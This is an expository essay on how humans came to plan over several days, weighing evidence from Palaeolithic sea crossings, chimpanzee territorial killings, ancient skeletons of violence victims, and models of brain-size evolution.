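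At half a knot, or a little under 1 km per hour, travelling 100 km in still water takes about 108 hours, or four and a half days. *Hunter-gatherer sea voyages extended to remotest Mediterranean islands* uses a higher speed of about 4 km per hour, from trials with a replica of a dugout canoe, to reconstruct how hunter-gatherers reached Malta about 8,500 years ago. At that speed, 100 km takes 25 hours, including about eight hours of darkness even in summer. A crossing of this length to Sahul would therefore probably have included at least one night, and more in a slower boat.

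The best experimental evidence comes from the Ryukyu Islands, a 1,200 km chain in south-western Japan, which people settled between 35,000 and 30,000 years ago. In *Palaeolithic voyage for invisible islands beyond the horizon*, Kaifu, Kuo and colleagues (2020) tracked buoys by satellite to see where the currents would take a drifting boat. They found that accidental drift can't explain the settlement of the islands.

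In July 2019, Yousuke Kaifu's team made one of the crossings, from Taiwan to Yonaguni. They published the results in June 2025, according to Japan's National Museum of Nature and Science (2025). To Vima's *Scientists recreate 30000 year old voyage across East China Sea* reports that the voyage took more than 45 hours in a 7.5 m dugout canoe, which the team had made with replicas of Palaeolithic stone tools. Scientific American's *Scientists Used Prehistoric Tools to Build a Canoe* gives the distance as 140 miles (225 km), so the average speed was about 5 km per hour. Yonaguni is visible only from fairly close by. Until it came into view, the crew could judge their direction from signs such as the land behind them, the sky, the swell and the wind, as Kaifu explains in a University of Tokyo statement.

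A 45-hour voyage includes one whole night and at least part of another, whatever time it starts. The experiment shows that people could have crossed in a dugout but not that they did, because no boat of that age survives in the region. The crew were also expert paddlers. Yu-Lin Chang, who led the simulations of the ancient ocean, says in Oman Observer's *With a primitive canoe, scientists replicate prehistoric seafaring* that conditions varied greatly and some voyages may have failed.

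The evidence that people planned sea crossings comes from what they had to do before they left. They needed a boat and drinking water, and had to wait for suitable weather. A canoe is also useful for fishing near the shore, but a group of men and women large enough to found a population is unlikely to have got into canoes together just to fish. Keeping to the goal overnight at sea is weak evidence by itself, because paddlers out of sight of land could hardly give up and go home. People whose canoe had drifted away from the coast would have paddled through the night just as hard.

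### Accidental drift to Flores and Sulawesi

Much earlier hominins also reached islands across deep water. *A Late Pleistocene archaic human tooth from Gua Dagang (Trader's Cave)* gives dates of perhaps 1.48 Ma for tools on Sulawesi and about 1.02 Ma for tools on Flores. If these hominins planned their crossings, multi-day planning could be more than a million years old. *A near-continuous archaeological record of Pleistocene human occupation at Leang Bulu Bettue* describes accidental arrival, without purpose-built boats, as more likely, and most of the evidence favours this view.

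*Discovering the opposite shore* (2021) simulates hominins trying to cross a strait. With its standard settings, about 4% of those who drifted at random while clinging to something floating got across, compared with about 63% of those who steered a raft. Even a 4% chance is enough if accidents keep happening. If a storm or flood carried one group out to sea every thousand years, the chance of at least one arriving within 100,000 years would be about 98% (1 − 0.96¹⁰⁰). This is only an illustration, since the real straits may have been harder to cross and a single survivor can't found a population. Still, there were several hundred thousand years in which hominins could have reached Flores by accident. Sulawesi is less clear, because the oldest proposed date for hominins there is close to the earliest evidence of *Homo erectus* in the region.

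Events after the arrival are more informative. The hominins on Flores seem to have been isolated for so long that they evolved into a small-bodied species, *Homo floresiensis*. People who could cross the strait whenever they liked would probably have kept coming and going. In the Ryukyus, by contrast, people settled a long chain of islands within about 5,000 years, which would have required a series of lucky accidents if the crossings were unplanned.

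### Ranking the cases

The table ranks the cases by how strongly they imply that someone kept a goal overnight, with the strongest first.

| Case | Date | Makers | Estimated time | Best explanation without a plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voyages to the Ryukyus | 35–30 ka | *Homo sapiens* | About two days for one crossing | Boats drifted away from the coast |
| Settlement of Sahul | At least 50 ka | *Homo sapiens* | One to several days for the longest crossing | Storms often swept large groups out to sea |
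| Elephants at Neumark-Nord | About 125 ka | Neanderthals | Three to five days, if they preserved the meat | Hundreds of people ate it fresh |
| Poisoned arrows at Umhlatuzana | About 60 ka | *Homo sapiens* | From under an hour to several days | Hunters made the poison and used it the same day |
| Snares at Sibudu | More than 60 ka | *Homo sapiens* | Often a night | People used nets |
| Marrow bones at Qesem | 420–200 ka | Unknown | Two weeks or more | People returned to leftovers |
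| Bone fat at Neumark-Nord | About 125 ka | Neanderthals | Hours per batch, or months if they stored bones | People came back after each hunt |
| Joined logs at Kalambo Falls | About 476 ka | Unknown | Possibly only hours | People finished the work in a day |
| Spears at Schöningen | About 200 ka | Neanderthals | Probably hours | People made or carried spears out of habit |
| Arrival on Flores and Sulawesi | More than 1 Ma | *Homo erectus* or a relative | Unknown | Hominins drifted there |

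Snares would rank above poison if archaeologists had direct evidence of them, because a hunter almost always has to leave a snare and come back to it. The elephants rank above both, even though nobody has found a drying rack, because it is hard to explain why a small group would strip a whole elephant for one day's food. The elephants are also the oldest of the five strongest cases and the only one involving Neanderthals.

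Qesem's position is the least certain. It has the longest well-supported delay in the table, but people could have left the bones there without meaning to eat them later. If further work confirms that they deliberately covered food with ash, Qesem would move up to around third place. The earliest good evidence of planning over several days would then be at least 75,000 years older than the elephants at Neumark-Nord.

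## Conflict between groups as a cause of planning

Neanderthals were probably preserving elephant meat over several days by about 125,000 years ago. The butchered bones suggest when people could plan that far ahead, but they don't explain why the ability had spread. Several researchers think it spread because of the danger from other people. People who have survived one attack at dawn may post a guard before the next, whereas a fig tree doesn't respond when chimpanzees start getting up early to reach it. If attackers and defenders had to keep outwitting each other, each improvement in one group's planning would have made better planning worthwhile for its neighbours.

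### Other people as the main danger

The American zoologist Richard Alexander argued that human ancestors became so good at coping with predators, hunger and weather that other humans became their main hostile force. Survival then depended heavily on predicting what rivals would do. Alexander thought people did this by building scenarios, in which they imagined how a dispute might go before committing themselves. This is close to episodic foresight, so his theory directly explains why selection would favour it. He also described groups racing each other to gain allies. The larger of two small groups usually wins a fight, so when one group recruits, its neighbours have to do the same.

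The psychologists Tooby and Cosmides (1988) note in *The Evolution of War and its Cognitive Foundations* that a single male elephant seal can keep many rivals away from a group of females, although the excluded males could defeat him if they attacked together. Tooby and Cosmides suggest that such coalitions are rare in other animals because they are hard to manage. Each member has to weigh his own risk, the chance of success, the value of the prize, how much everyone contributes and how they will share the gains. Members also have to notice who hangs back, and punish or exclude him. Tooby and Cosmides call this arrangement the "risk contract of war".

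They also explain why men might fight even if some of them will die. Suppose ten men and ten women would have 50 children in total, or five per man. If two men die in a successful attack and the survivors father all 50 children, each survivor has 6.25. The average for the original ten is still five, so anything they win is a net gain. The argument assumes that victory is certain, that nobody knows in advance who will die, and that children don't need their fathers' work.

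None of these calculations has to be made days ahead. A man can count the friends beside him just before an attack, and he can remember who ran away last time without planning anything. Some animals with much less foresight than humans also kill in groups. *Boundary Patrols and Intergroup Encounters in Wild Chimpanzees* (Watts and Mitani, 2001) lists spotted hyenas, lions, wolves and cheetahs among the mammals that make lethal group attacks on their neighbours. Tooby and Cosmides therefore offer a better explanation of how people came to judge allies and odds than of how they came to plan over days.

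Planning is more central to the work of the primatologist Richard Wrangham. According to his *imbalance-of-power hypothesis*, which Watts and Mitani summarise, attackers kill when they outnumber a victim so heavily that they risk little, and they benefit later because the weakened neighbours give way. Wrangham also distinguishes reactive aggression, an outburst against an immediate threat, from proactive aggression, a deliberate attack at a time the attacker chooses. He argues that humans are less prone than chimpanzees to reactive aggression but very capable of proactive aggression. In some of his examples, several men secretly agree to kill a bully in their own group and have to act normally around him until the right moment. Planned killing could therefore have favoured secrecy and patience even if groups seldom fought each other.

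### From a raid to a longer plan

Put together, these ideas suggest the following route from raiding to planning over days:

1. Killing neighbours pays if it brings land, food or mates and costs the attackers little.
2. It costs little only when the attackers outnumber or surprise their victims, so they benefit from knowing where the victims are and choosing their moment.
3. The neighbours respond by staying together, keeping watch or moving camp.
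4. Attackers then have to approach from farther away, arrive while people are asleep, and hide their intentions from anyone who might give a warning.
5. This can put a night or more between the decision and the attack. Anyone who loses interest, lights a fire or goes home hungry can ruin it.
6. People who can keep to such a plan leave more descendants, and defenders also do better if they think further ahead.

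The anthropologist Napoleon Chagnon described raids like this among the Yanomamö of the Amazon. Before they left, the raiders rehearsed by attacking a dummy, and women packed plantains for the walk, which could take several days. On the last night the raiders went without a fire, however cold it was, and attacked at dawn. This is clearly multi-day planning, but the Yanomamö have gardens that can supply a raid and villages that stay in one place long enough to be a target, and early hominins had neither.

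Raids on foot can require a night away even when the journey doesn't take several days. Walking to a camp 25 km away takes about five and a half hours, so raiders who want to arrive at dawn have to leave around midnight or sleep on the way.

The last step in the list is the most doubtful. If one man plans a raid that wins land for everybody, a man who never plans benefits just as much. Tooby and Cosmides reply that the gains are usually unequal, since a leader with many relatives in the group has more at stake. But a raid may need only one good planner and a dozen followers, in which case raiding would favour a willingness to follow at least as much as an ability to plan. People could also have learned to plan for some other reason, which then made them able to raid, so even good evidence of planned raids wouldn't show that raiding came first.

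### Chimpanzees on patrol

Chimpanzees provide the best evidence of how much planning it takes to attack neighbours. Males sometimes walk in single file along or across the border of their territory. They are unusually silent, rarely eat, and stop to listen and to inspect strangers' nests. Watts and Mitani followed 52 such patrols at Ngogo, in Uganda's Kibale National Park. The patrols had 13 members on average and took place about every ten days. Some lasted hours.

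The patrollers heard or met neighbours on 19 of the 52 patrols and attacked during seven. The victims that observers could see were females, with or without young, and no males were with them. Patrols that approached or attacked strangers tended to be larger than those that avoided them, as Wrangham's hypothesis predicts, but the difference wasn't statistically significant. The largest patrol, with 27 members, ran away when it heard calls from what was probably another large party.

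Male chimpanzees on patrol could be responding to one thing after another, although they look purposeful because they give up feeding time and set off without any immediate threat. A group of males near the border may become tense and quiet, follow each other towards a strange smell or sound, and attack if they find another chimpanzee alone. *Sex differences in the movement patterns of free-ranging chimpanzees* (2009) describes males that generally made no special patrols but crossed their borders because they kept moving forwards as they fed.

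Even people who have watched these attacks dispute that they are planned killings. In Yale Alumni Magazine's *Land grab*, Watts says that chimpanzees look for opportunities to attack, but he doubts that they can set out intending to kill another chimpanzee. The difference matters because attackers who intend to kill, and not only to attack, may have to come back after the fight if their victim survives.

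Patrols also seem to need little of the enforcement that Tooby and Cosmides describe. At Ngogo, males joined 77% of the patrols that set off while they were present. *Correlates of individual participation in boundary patrols* reports a similar rate at Gombe in Tanzania, about 75%, and concludes that males had little temptation to leave the work to others. According to The Leakey Foundation's *Ngogo Chimpanzees on Patrol*, males who stay behind are not punished.

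The same article reports that males without offspring often patrolled too. Twenty years of records suggest that they may benefit years later, because patrolling helped the group grow and most of them would probably go on to have offspring. A male doesn't have to foresee this benefit to patrol, just as a squirrel doesn't have to know about winter to bury a nut.

### Listening from hilltops

Chimpanzees in Taï National Park seem to prepare for possible encounters by listening from high ground. Lemoine, Samuni and colleagues tracked two neighbouring communities at the same time for three years (*Chimpanzees make tactical use of high elevation in territorial contexts*, 2023). They recorded 717 occasions when chimpanzees climbed a high hill in the area where the two territories overlapped. The chimpanzees stopped for at least five minutes on 58% of the occasions when they were heading towards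 the border, and on 25% of those when they were heading back.

Forest blocks the view from most of these hills, but sound carries well there. The chimpanzees were also more likely to rest on high ground near the border than on equally high ground in the middle of their territory, so tiredness from the climb can't fully explain the stops. Resting is quieter than eating or walking, which makes it easier to hear rivals.

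Lemoine and colleagues then looked at where the chimpanzees went in the half hour after a stop. After a stop at low elevation, the estimated chance that they would advance towards their rivals was about 40%, however far away the rivals were. After a stop on a 250 m hilltop, it was 40% when the rivals were 500 m away and 60% when they were 3 km away. We would expect this if chimpanzees on a hill listened for rivals and advanced when they heard none. However, the difference between high and low places narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.054).

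Some of the other predictions failed. Chimpanzees were no more likely to stop when their party was small, although small parties have more to fear. They were less likely to stop on a hill if they climbed more hills later that day, which Lemoine and colleagues interpret as a sign that the chimpanzees knew which hills lay ahead. But the hilltop stops in the analysis of later movements lasted 38 minutes on average. A party that spends that long on one hill has less time to reach others, so the pattern could arise without knowledge of the route.

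Lemoine and colleagues suggest that the chimpanzees follow a plan that unfolds over hours and kilometres, but acknowledge that they did not test this directly. A simpler rule, such as stopping to listen on any hill when heading into danger, would explain most of the results. Either way, the whole trip fits into a day, so although the use of hilltops is good evidence that chimpanzees gather information before taking a risk, it is not evidence that they keep an aggressive goal overnight.

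### Ten years of killing at Ngogo

Over a longer period, the attacks at Ngogo look like a successful military campaign. Wood, Watts and colleagues (2025) report in *Female fertility and infant survivorship increase following lethal intergroup aggression* that the Ngogo chimpanzees killed 21 neighbours between 1998 and 2008, 13 of whom lived to the north-east. In 2009 the community moved into that area and enlarged its territory by 6.4 km², or 22%.

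| | Three years before the expansion | Three years after |
|---|---|---|
| Births | 15 | 37 |
| Chance that an infant died before age three | 41% | 8% |
| Expected offspring reaching age three, for a female living to 50 | 2.2 | 7.4 |

Wood and colleagues checked whether fruit had become more plentiful and found no increase in the proportion of trees bearing it. They think the females ate better because they had more land, and that infants may have been safer with fewer hostile neighbours. This study provides the strongest evidence for the first step of the argument, that killing neighbours can benefit the attackers. The evidence comes from only one expansion, and other things may have changed around the same time. But even a much smaller benefit would matter over many generations.

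However, a community could gain land through a decade-long campaign without any of its members planning beyond the same afternoon. Suppose males attack whenever they find a neighbour alone, and avoid places where they often meet strong resistance. Each death makes the area slightly safer to visit, so they go there more often, until one year the females and young come too. Food could also explain the choice of target. Watts and Mitani note that most of the large fruit crops in 1998 and 1999 were in the central and eastern parts of the territory, so the males may have patrolled on that side because they were already feeding there.

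Sandel, He and colleagues (2026) report in *Lethal conflict after group fission in wild chimpanzees* that two clusters of Ngogo chimpanzees began to avoid each other in 2015 and had become separate groups by 2018. Over the next seven years, one group made 24 attacks on the other and killed at least seven mature males and 17 infants. UT Austin's *First Clearly Documented Split in World's Largest Known Chimpanzee Community* (2026) puts the groups at 83 and 107 members when they split. The smaller group did the killing, which is compatible with Wrangham's hypothesis because chimpanzees travel in small parties and attackers only have to outnumber whoever they meet.

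The only similar case comes from Gombe in the 1970s. Live Science's *Chimpanzees in Uganda are locked in a deadly 'civil war'* reports that males of one faction killed all six males and a female of the other over four years. Both conflicts show that chimpanzees can remain hostile to particular individuals for years. But lasting hostility is different from goal persistence. A person may dislike a neighbour for ten years and insult him whenever they meet, without arranging any of the meetings. At Ngogo, the 24 attacks in seven years averaged one every three and a half months, and nothing suggests that the males were preparing for the next attack in between.

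### Did the common ancestor raid its neighbours?

In *Groups in Mind* (2010), Tooby and Cosmides write that war is older than the human species. They infer from chimpanzees that it has been a selection pressure on human ancestors for at least six million years. Chimpanzees kill each other often enough to make this inference plausible. According to *Parochial cooperation in wild chimpanzees*, attacks between groups killed between 69 and 287 of every 100,000 chimpanzees per year in nine communities, a rate comparable to that among recent hunter-gatherers and small-scale farmers. In a community of 150, that would be one death every two to ten years.

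But *A case of intercommunity lethal aggression by chimpanzees* points out that humans and chimpanzees could have inherited this behaviour from a common ancestor or evolved it separately. Bonobos are as closely related to us as chimpanzees are, and they often feed and groom with their neighbours. The first known death after a bonobo attack on another group was that of an infant in 2024. *A lethal incident during an intergroup encounter in bonobos* (Gareta García, Fornof and colleagues, 2026) reports that five or six bonobos attacked the infant's mother. Members of the attackers' group then carried the infant around until she died the next day. No bonobo was seen attacking the infant during the assault on her mother, and an adult female apparently tried to nurse her. Because chimpanzees raid their neighbours and bonobos mostly don't, we can't infer from living apes what the first hominins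 did.

### Wounded and eaten hominins

Skeletons might settle the question, but most of the relevant finds are either very ambiguous or fairly recent.

| Site | Date | Individuals | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gran Dolina, Spain | About 850 ka | About 11 | Cut marks on many bones |
| Sima de los Huesos, Spain | About 430 ka | At least 28 | Two blows to one skull |
| Goyet, Belgium | 45–41 ka | At least 6 | Butchered women and children, probably not local |
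| Jebel Sahaba, Sudan | At least 13.4 ka | 61 | Injuries on 41 skeletons, many from spears or arrows |
| Nataruk, Kenya | About 10 ka | At least 27 | Weapon injuries on up to 10 of 12 fairly complete skeletons |

The remains at Gran Dolina belong to *Homo antecessor*, an early European species. In 2025 the excavators announced a neck vertebra of a child aged between two and four, with cut marks apparently made when someone removed the head. Palmira Saladié and colleagues had argued in 2012 that the victims came from other groups. Many of the victims were children or adolescents, and chimpanzees also often kill the young of neighbouring groups. But children probably died often in every group then. Cut marks show what happened to a body after death, so people may also have eaten members of their own group who had died of illness or hunger.

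The Sima de los Huesos, a pit in the same hills, contains much clearer evidence of a killing. Nohemi Sala and colleagues showed in 2015 that one skull had two holes above the left eye, made around the time of death. The holes have nearly the same shape but slightly different angles, which suggests two blows with the same object. A fall into the pit is unlikely to have made them. However, the killer could have been a stranger or a relative, and the attack could just as well have resulted from a quarrel as from a plan.

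Quentin Cosnefroy and colleagues concluded in 2025 that the butchered Neanderthals at Goyet included at least four women or adolescent girls, a child and a newborn. Sulphur in their bones suggests that they did not come from the area. A group that ate its own dead should sometimes have eaten men too, so the researchers suspect that the victims were outsiders and that groups were in conflict. The women may instead have joined the local group shortly before they died, since genetic studies suggest that Neanderthal women often moved to their partner's group. This would explain the sulphur, though not the lack of men. The people who ate them may have been Neanderthals or *Homo sapiens*, who had reached northern Europe by then.

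Archaeologists excavated the Jebel Sahaba cemetery in the Nile Valley in the 1960s and long attributed the deaths to a single massacre. In 2021, Isabelle Crevecoeur and colleagues reported more than 100 previously unrecorded injuries after re-examining the skeletons. Some people had both healed and fresh wounds, so they must have survived one attack and suffered another later. The researchers therefore think the dead were victims of repeated raids or ambushes. This is strong evidence for the kind of conflict the hypothesis requires, but the wounds don't show whether the raiders had travelled for hours or days.

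The dead at Nataruk lay beside a former lagoon near Lake Turkana. Marta Mirazón Lahr and colleagues argued in 2016 that another group had massacred them. Some had fragments of stone weapons in or near their bones, including obsidian, which was rare in the area and which the attackers may have brought with them. Others had crushed skulls. The researchers suggest that the attackers carried clubs as well as arrows, which people out fishing or hunting would be less likely to do. If so, they had at least prepared before leaving home. Christopher Stojanowski and colleagues replied that the weight of the sediment could have crushed some of the skulls and that people may have buried the bodies over time. Their objection weakens the case for a single massacre more than the case for violence, because sediment can't explain the stone blade found in a skull.

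### Did spears make raiding too dangerous?

The anthropologist Raymond Kelly accepted in 2005 that early hominins may have killed their neighbours much as chimpanzees do, but argued that they stopped from around 400,000 years ago until about the time of Jebel Sahaba. He attributed the change to the throwing spear. Five unarmed chimpanzees can hold down and kill a sixth at little risk, but a man with a spear, who knows the ground better than five intruders do, can hide in the bushes and kill one of them before they see him. Groups would then have done better to stay on good terms with their neighbours.

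If he is right, groups fought least during the period that has the first good evidence of multi-day planning, so conflict is unlikely to have been its main cause. But his date depended on the spears from Schöningen, which may be only about 200,000 years old. Other European spears are older, though it isn't clear that people threw them, let alone at each other.

In *Groups in Mind*, by contrast, Tooby and Cosmides expect projectile weapons to have intensified warfare. Among unarmed attackers, those who strike hardest also get hurt the most, so each has a reason to hang back. Weapons that work quickly and at a distance spread the danger more randomly over the group, which makes it easier for everyone to join in.

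Which effect is stronger probably depends on whether the attackers surprise the defenders. Kelly describes a defender who is awake and hiding, but a sleeping defender could not use a spear. If spears made it too dangerous to wander into a neighbour's territory, only carefully prepared raids would have been worthwhile. Kelly's argument could therefore mean that raids became rarer but required more planning. It is hard to say whether a few demanding raids would favour planners more than many easy ones.

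In 2013, Douglas Fry and Patrik Söderberg questioned whether nomadic foragers were very warlike. They collected 148 cases of lethal violence from early descriptions of 21 such societies, with nearly half of the cases coming from one society, the Tiwi of northern Australia. In more than half of the 148 cases, one person had acted alone. Most killings arose from personal disputes, family feuds, accidents or executions within the group. Fry and Söderberg concluded that most of this violence was homicide and that war was not typical of nomadic foragers.

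One reply is that many of these societies lived under colonial governments or beside more powerful farmers, who could have suppressed raiding before anyone described it. Counting cases also gives a quarrel with one death the same weight as a raid with ten. In *The controversial origins of war and peace*, Glowacki (2024) finds some support for both the view that war has deep evolutionary roots and the view that it is recent. In a reply to a later paper by Fry, Glowacki argues that there is robust evidence of war among mobile hunter-gatherers (linked from Boston University's *Prof Luke Glowacki’s blog post & article*).

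Fry and Söderberg's results are a more serious problem for Alexander's argument than for Wrangham's. If most killers acted alone and for personal reasons, large hostile groups were probably not the main danger people faced. But a man who waits three weeks for a chance to avenge his brother is planning over many days, even if the killing is not an act of war. Fry and Söderberg classified killings by who killed whom and why, which gives little information about how long the killer had prepared.

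*Evidence from over 30 studies suggests the existence of evolved adaptations* (Bartusevičius, Amini Hajibashi and colleagues, 2026) reports experiments with about 12,000 people, which found signs that people are specialised in detecting hostile groups, judging their numbers and assessing the threat. If evolution produced these abilities, fighting between groups was probably common for a long time. The results therefore support the conflict part of the hypothesis, but they leave open whether conflict led to planning, because noticing and counting enemies is useful in the first seconds of an encounter.

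### War deaths, altruism and planning

In 2009, the economist Samuel Bowles tried to calculate whether war was deadly enough for altruism to spread during human evolution. From archaeological sites and descriptions of recent foragers, he estimated that war caused about 14% of adult deaths on average. In his model, altruists make their group more likely to win but have fewer children than its selfish members.

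Without conflict between groups, altruism dies out. If altruists have 3% fewer children, they shrink from 90% of the population to 10% in about 150 generations. With conflict, selection pulls in two directions. Let *c* be the cost to an altruist compared with others in the group, and let *b* be the advantage per member of a group made up entirely of altruists over a group with none. Let *F* be the share of genetic variation that lies between groups and not within them. Altruism spreads if

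*F* × *b* > (1 − *F*) × *c*

Bowles estimated *F* at roughly 8% for recent hunter-gatherers. The group advantage then has to be at least 11.5 times the individual's loss (0.92 / 0.08). If altruism reduces an individual's number of children by 3%, the members of an altruistic group would need about 35% more children. A group that takes over its neighbours' land might achieve an increase that large. The increase in births at Ngogo was much larger, at least for a few years.

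Bowles concluded that war could have allowed altruism to spread even when it considerably reduced the altruist's own reproductive success. The weakest part of his argument is his estimate of the death rate from war, because most of his sites are less than 14,000 years old, including Jebel Sahaba, which has one of the highest rates. If Kelly is right about the period before then, Bowles's average is far too high for that period.

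Even if Bowles is right that conflict between groups favoured altruism, that wouldn't explain planning, because people can have either trait without the other. Someone who jumps in front of a spear to save a friend hasn't planned anything, and someone who spends a week arranging to avoid the most dangerous part of a raid is planning for selfish reasons. A group of brave but impulsive people might do well in Bowles's model and still be unable to organise an attack two days ahead.

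Bowles's equation suggests how selection might act on planning. Altruism needs a large group advantage to spread because it leaves the individual worse off. If planners get more food or avoid more danger than others in their own group, *c* is negative, and planning spreads even if it gives the group no advantage. War could then speed up the process without being necessary for it. If planning instead leaves the individual worse off, for example because it needs a larger brain that uses more energy, the benefits in war could matter a great deal. Bowles didn't model either case.

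### Which came first?

If conflict between groups caused multi-day planning, conflict should have come first, but skeletons alone don't show that it did. Goyet is the oldest of these sites where the victims were probably outsiders, and it is about 80,000 years younger than the evidence of planning from the elephants at Neumark-Nord. Sima de los Huesos and Gran Dolina are older than the elephants, but nobody knows whether one group attacked another at either site.

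This doesn't refute the hypothesis, because most violence leaves no trace on bones. The archaeologist George Milner found in nineteenth-century American records that only about a third of arrow wounds damaged bone. Few skeletons survive from before people began burying their dead, and most are incomplete. Groups could therefore have raided their neighbours for 100,000 years without leaving any skeletal proof.

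Chimpanzees also fight neighbouring groups, so conflict between groups may be millions of years older than multi-day planning. If hostile neighbours were enough to produce such planning, chimpanzees should have evolved it too, since their ancestors would have faced the same pressure for just as long. But in the studies so far, no ape has kept a goal for more than one night.

Short distances may partly explain why conflict has not led chimpanzees to plan over several days. After its expansion, the Ngogo chimpanzees' territory covered about 35 km². If it were a circle, the border would be 3.3 km from the centre, or little more than an hour's walk. Males can feed in the morning, patrol the border and be back well before dark, so they would gain very little from planning for the next day. Raiders whose neighbours camp 25 km away have to plan for at least part of a night. Conflict could therefore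 have favoured longer plans only once hominins were living much farther apart than chimpanzees do. Groups that far apart would also have met less often and had fewer chances to fight.

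## Foraging, cooperation and conflict compared as causes

Raiders need to plan for overnight trips only if their neighbours live far away, and the distance between groups depends largely on food. Scattered food could have favoured planning by spreading groups out and making raids more demanding, or it could have favoured planning even without conflict. Other researchers think hominins became better planners because they relied on skills that take years to learn, or on food they could get only by working together.

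### What each explanation predicts

Ripe fruit is harder to keep track of than leaves, because it appears in different places at different times. According to the *ecological-intelligence hypothesis*, animals that eat such food benefit more from a good memory, flexibility and self-control. The chimpanzees that got up early for distant fruit may be an example, but they could reach the figs the same morning. If the next good patch is two days' walk away, people have to leave before they run out of food and take some with them.

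Winters and dry seasons should favour planning too, because people who store food are less likely to starve. An instinct to store food, like a squirrel's, works only while the same foods ripen in the same season. Hominins who moved into new regions, or whose climate kept changing, would have had to work out again what to store and when. If foraging was the main cause, the earliest evidence of planning over days should come from places with long lean seasons or widely separated patches of food.

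In 2000, the anthropologist Hillard Kaplan and colleagues proposed that humans became intelligent, long-lived and slow to mature because they depended on foods that are nutritious but hard to get. Chimpanzees mostly eat food they can pick, whereas recent foragers mostly eat meat and foods they have to extract, such as roots, nuts and honey. Hunters often do best in their thirties or later, well after they are strongest. Children and teenagers usually eat more than they bring home, so adults have to feed them for years.

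Some of the skills a child learns may involve planning, because someone who sets snares or dries meat has to do the work a day or more before eating the food. Feeding a child for years doesn't require a plan, since the child is hungry every day. If planning developed with these foraging skills, it should have improved gradually as childhoods got longer and people ate more foods that were hard to get. In 2001, Christopher Dean and colleagues concluded from growth lines in fossil teeth that early *Homo* grew up faster than people do today, which suggests that a fully human childhood developed late.

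The psychologist Michael Tomasello thinks cooperation was more important. He argues that by about 400,000 years ago hominins depended on foraging together, so each needed good partners and had to be one. In his view, they formed joint goals and each felt bound to see the task through. In 2012, he, Katharina Hamann and Felix Warneken reported an experiment in which two children worked together but one got a reward early. Three-and-a-half-year-olds often kept helping until their partner had a reward too.

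The children persisted with a goal after getting what they wanted for themselves, though only for minutes. Concern for reputation could similarly keep a person committed over several days. Someone who agrees to help with tomorrow's hunt and then wanders off after honey may not be asked again. If cooperation was the main cause, planning over days should appear along with large-game hunting, food sharing and other work that one person can't do alone.

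| Proposed cause | When and where planning over days should appear | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Scattered and seasonal food | Where lean seasons are long or patches of food are days apart | Hominins lived in England about 500,000 years ago, long before the first good evidence of preserved food |
| Skills learned over years | Gradually, with longer childhoods and foods that are harder to get | A skill can take years to learn but only minutes to use |
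| Cooperative foraging | With large game and food sharing | An ambush like those at Schöningen needs several people but may take only hours |
| Conflict between groups | Where raiders had to travel overnight and had something to gain | The oldest good evidence of attacks on outsiders is younger than the elephants at Neumark-Nord |

The elephants don't help much in choosing between the three food explanations, because preserving tonnes of meat in a country with cold winters would have taken foresight, skill and many helpers. Snares at Sibudu would help more if archaeologists could confirm that people used them there. One person can snare a blue duiker, and winters in KwaZulu-Natal are mild, so learned skill would explain the snares better than cooperation or a long lean season. At Nyayanga, more than two million years earlier, food and good stone were in different places, but a toolmaker could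 walk between them in a day.

### The energy cost of a human-sized brain

Because archaeological evidence often fits several explanations, some researchers have tried to compare them with a mathematical model. González-Forero and Gardner (2018), in *Inference of ecological and social drivers of human brain-size evolution*, asked what kinds of challenges would lead to a brain as large as ours. Their model considers only females, and works as follows:

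1. A female divides her energy between her brain, her reproductive tissue and the rest of her body.
2. Her brain uses some of its share to learn and remember skills for getting more energy.
3. She applies these skills to four types of challenges, which she meets in fixed proportions. She may forage alone, forage with a partner, compete against another individual, or join a partner in competing against another pair.
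4. The energy she gets depends on her own skill and, in the three social challenges, on the skill of the others involved.
5. Evolution adjusts how females divide their energy at each age, until no other division would leave more offspring.

In *Evolutionary–developmental (evo-devo) dynamics of hominin brain size*, González-Forero (2024) uses a figure of 313 megajoules a year to maintain each kilogram of brain, about ten times the figure for ordinary body tissue. At that rate, a 1.3 kg brain needs about 407 megajoules a year, or 270 kilocalories a day. In the model, half of this energy goes towards skills, and remembering one terabyte of skill takes 50 megajoules a year, so the brain can maintain about four terabytes. Growing such a brain is worthwhile only if the skills bring in enough extra energy.

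González-Forero and Gardner searched for the mix of challenges that came closest to producing the brain and body size of an adult woman.

| Challenge | Share in the best match | Usual effect of increasing this share |
|---|---|---|
| Foraging alone | 60% | Larger brain |
| Foraging with a partner | 30% | Smaller brain, since each can rely on the other's skill |
| Competition between pairs, representing groups | 10% | Smaller brain, but an even greater reduction in body size |
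| Competition between individuals | 0% | Body too small, or no growth of brain or body |

These percentages describe the challenges females face, not how much each type of challenge contributed to brain size, so the 10% for competition between groups doesn't mean that conflict produced a tenth of our brain growth. In the best match, both cooperation and conflict make the brain smaller than it would be if everyone foraged alone.

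This result contradicts the idea that rivals who keep outwitting each other will end up with ever larger brains. Such arms races do begin in the model, but they don't lead to stable, human-sized brains. McElreath (2018), in *Sizing up human brain evolution*, explains that a competitor's skill can rise along with one's own, so further learning brings in little extra energy. Foraging is different because buried roots, for example, don't get deeper as people get better at digging.

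### Is 60/30/10 a measurement?

The percentages are the values that make the model fit, and nobody has checked them against how ancient people spent their time. *Why did the human brain size evolve?* (González-Forero and Gómez-Robles, 2025) lists 26 parameters, 12 of them taken directly from data. The researchers adjusted another five by hand until the growth curves looked roughly right, and found the three that set the mix of challenges by searching for the best match. A model with different assumptions might fit equally well with a different mix.

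Some of the model's other results are doubtful. In the model, Neanderthals spend 20% of their foraging effort on cooperative challenges, half the 40% that *Homo sapiens* spend on working with others, including against rivals. That seems low for people who butchered elephants together, although they may have done so only once every few years. Early hominins in the model also get most of their food together, while later ones rely more on themselves, the opposite of what Tomasello proposes. Over evolutionary time, the simulated Neanderthals reach their full brain size much too early, and the brain of *Homo habilis*, an early member of our genus, swings between 400 g and almost 1,000 g before settling at a realistic size.

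Culture may be the model's most important omission. In the model, a human-sized brain evolves only if learning remains beneficial as a young person becomes more skilled. González-Forero and Gardner suggest that this could happen when people learn from knowledge others have built up, which would fit Kaplan's emphasis on a long period of learning. But McElreath points out that the model doesn't include culture, so the connection remains speculative.

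The 2024 version follows the brain as it evolves from about 0.6 to 1.3 kg. Selection never favours a larger brain directly. It favours having more mature egg follicles later in life, and mutations that increase brain size also tend to increase the number of these follicles under certain conditions, including a challenging environment and learning that continues to bring benefits.

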